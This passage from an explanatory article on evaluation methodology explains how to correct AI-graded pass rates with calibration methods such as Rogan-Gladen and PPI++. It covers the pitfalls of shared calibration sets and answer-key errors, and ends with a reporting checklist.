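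The same study shows why an evaluator should correct the pass rate itself and not the average score. Even after the researchers adjusted the AI scores to have almost exactly the right average, applying a cut-off to them gave a typical error of 10.7 percentage points in the share of items accepted. Adjusting the chance of acceptance directly reduced the overall error to at most 0.1 points. But a constant set without the AI grader did about as well, so an accurate corrected pass rate doesn't prove that the grader contributed anything.

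### What each method assumes

PPI and PPI++ require the sample that experts grade to come from the same population as the other outputs, which a random draw ensures. Rogan-Gladen requires only that the grader's sensitivity and specificity be the same in the calibration set as in the outputs being evaluated. The share of good outputs can differ between the two, so evaluators can reuse an old calibration set.

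Suppose the true pass rate is 75% in an old calibration set and 50% for a new system. The grader in the example passes 75% of the old outputs and 60% of the new ones. Rogan-Gladen still gives 50%. PPI gives 75 + (60 − 75) = 60%, the same as the uncorrected rate, and PPI++ with a weight of 0.5 gives 67.5%, which is worse.

Reusing a calibration set saves a lot of expert time because a new system needs no new human verdicts. But it works only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the new system's outputs as on the calibration set.

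### When the grader's errors depend on the system

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, argues that evaluators often can't rely on this assumption, especially when they compare two systems. If the systems share a calibration set, the Rogan-Gladen formula for the gap between them reduces to:

corrected gap = observed gap ÷ J

As long as J is positive, the correction can't change which system has the higher pass rate. If the grader's uneven errors have put the wrong system ahead, dividing by J widens its false lead.

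Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two AI graders then saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct option. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. The shared calibration set included only Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were the existing model and Gemma a new one. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the grader and 95% intervals in brackets.

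| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the grader Mistral Large marked only 75% of Gemma's correct answers as correct, compared with 99% of Qwen's. The uncorrected pass rates therefore put Qwen ahead, and shared calibration increased this false lead from 13 points to 33, with an interval far from zero. The other grader, Gemma 4 31B, also reversed the ranking.

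Separate calibration sets removed the false certainty, but J was only 0.09 for Gemma's biology answers, so the Rogan-Gladen interval became too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead by about 10 points. With such a weak grader, PPI++ relies almost entirely on the human verdicts, so the error may have come from calibration questions that happened to favor Gemma. Sharing a calibration set doesn't solve the problem for PPI++ either. Fiedler shows that removing the bias then requires a weight of 1 ÷ J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan-Gladen correction.

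Fiedler proposes two checks before trusting a corrected comparison: whether J is large enough for both systems, and whether the difference in J between them (ΔJ) is close to zero. In biology, both checks gave a clear warning, with a ΔJ of −0.29 and an interval from −0.46 to −0.13. In mathematics, ΔJ was −0.12 and its interval just included zero, yet shared calibration produced a confident lead for Qwen when the two models were practically tied. Fiedler therefore treats the checks only as warnings, since passing them doesn't prove that sharing calibration is safe.

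ΔJ can also miss a serious problem, because J combines sensitivity and specificity, which may move in opposite directions. If J is 0.5 and the grader has 10 points more sensitivity and 10 points less specificity on a new system than in the calibration set, ΔJ is zero but the corrected rate is 20 points too high. Similarly, when Mistral Large graded answers to engineering questions, the interval for ΔJ included zero, but specificity was 16 points lower for Gemma's answers than for Qwen's. Shared calibration turned a true gap of 1.2 points into 20.8. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would have revealed the difference.

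### What the corrected number estimates

A corrected pass rate estimates the share of outputs that would pass if human reviewers judged all of them. This equals the share of good outputs only if the reviewers' verdicts are all correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when human verdicts contain errors, a grader's measured sensitivity and specificity describe its agreement with the annotators, not its correctness.

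Suppose 90% of a system's outputs are good, and the experts correctly pass 90% of the good ones and fail 90% of the bad ones. They would pass 82% of the outputs, so both methods would be estimating 82% rather than the true 90%, however large the calibration set. An evaluator who knows the experts' error rates can correct for them too, provided the experts and the AI grader make their mistakes independently. Independence is doubtful if the same ambiguous question or convincing false argument misleads both.

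Experts sometimes disagree because they apply different standards, and the target of the correction then depends on which experts are chosen. In the mock Thai bar examination, the target would have been a pass rate of 60% if calibrated to Examiner A and 93% if calibrated to Examiner C. A majority vote or a discussion produces a single reference, but a different panel might have produced a different one. Lee and colleagues assume that the experts agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements.

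Answer keys can contain mistakes because experts write them, even though they look more objective. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 50 unpublished theoretical physics calculations by comparing each final answer with an expert's solution. This comparison initially marked several of GPT-6 Astra's correct answers wrong because the experts' solutions contained subtle errors, which the researchers found when they consulted the experts. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. The researchers also accepted more than one answer to two other problems, which had left a convention open.

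A few errors in a key can ruin a correction for a strong system, because the system produces few bad outputs for estimating specificity. Suppose 98 of 100 outputs are correct, but the key wrongly marks four of those 98 as bad. A perfect grader would pass four of the six outputs that the key calls bad, so its measured specificity would be only 33%. The Rogan-Gladen formula would then lower the grader's pass rate from the correct 98% to 94%.

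In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined 308 questions from six published physics benchmarks where a model's answer had been marked wrong. They blamed the question or its reference solution in 194 cases, the automated grader in 95 and the model in only 19. One grading program gave no credit for an answer algebraically identical to the key.

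On CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems about the physics of materials, the experts repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped one. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61% to 87% with the same AI grader. Its score on the physics questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* rose from 47% to 79%, but there the experts removed 86 of the 202 questions instead of repairing them. The model answered about 96 of 202 questions correctly before the audit and 91 of 116 after it, so nearly all of the increase came from the smaller number of questions. The higher score doesn't show how the model would do on corrected versions of the removed questions.

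On four of the six benchmarks, the audit covered only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had repeatedly failed. This is an efficient way to find faults that lower a score, but it misses wrong answers that the key or grader accepted. An evaluator who wants an unbiased reference should also check a random sample of the outputs that passed.

### What to disclose

Fiedler provides a checklist for reporting AI-graded results, most of which applies to any grader. Combined with the problems above, it suggests that an evaluation report should include:

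- the uncorrected pass rate, the number of outputs, and the exact grader, prompt, cut-off and voting rule, including how the evaluator counted missing verdicts;
- four counts from the calibration set for each system: good outputs passed, good outputs failed, bad outputs passed and bad outputs failed;
- how the evaluator chose the calibration outputs, which systems produced them, and whether several systems share one calibration set;
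- who supplied the reference judgments, how often they disagreed, how they settled disagreements, and whether anyone checked the answer key;
- the correction method, if any, and a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in both the test outputs and the calibration set;
- for a comparison, the difference in sensitivity and in specificity between the systems, with intervals.

The four counts are more useful than an agreement rate because they show the direction of the grader's errors. A developer could report them in a few sentences: "The grader passed 600 of 1,000 outputs. Experts judged a separate random sample of 200 outputs from the same system and found 100 good. The grader passed 90 of the 100 good outputs and 30 of the 100 bad ones." Readers can calculate either correction and its margin of error from those numbers.
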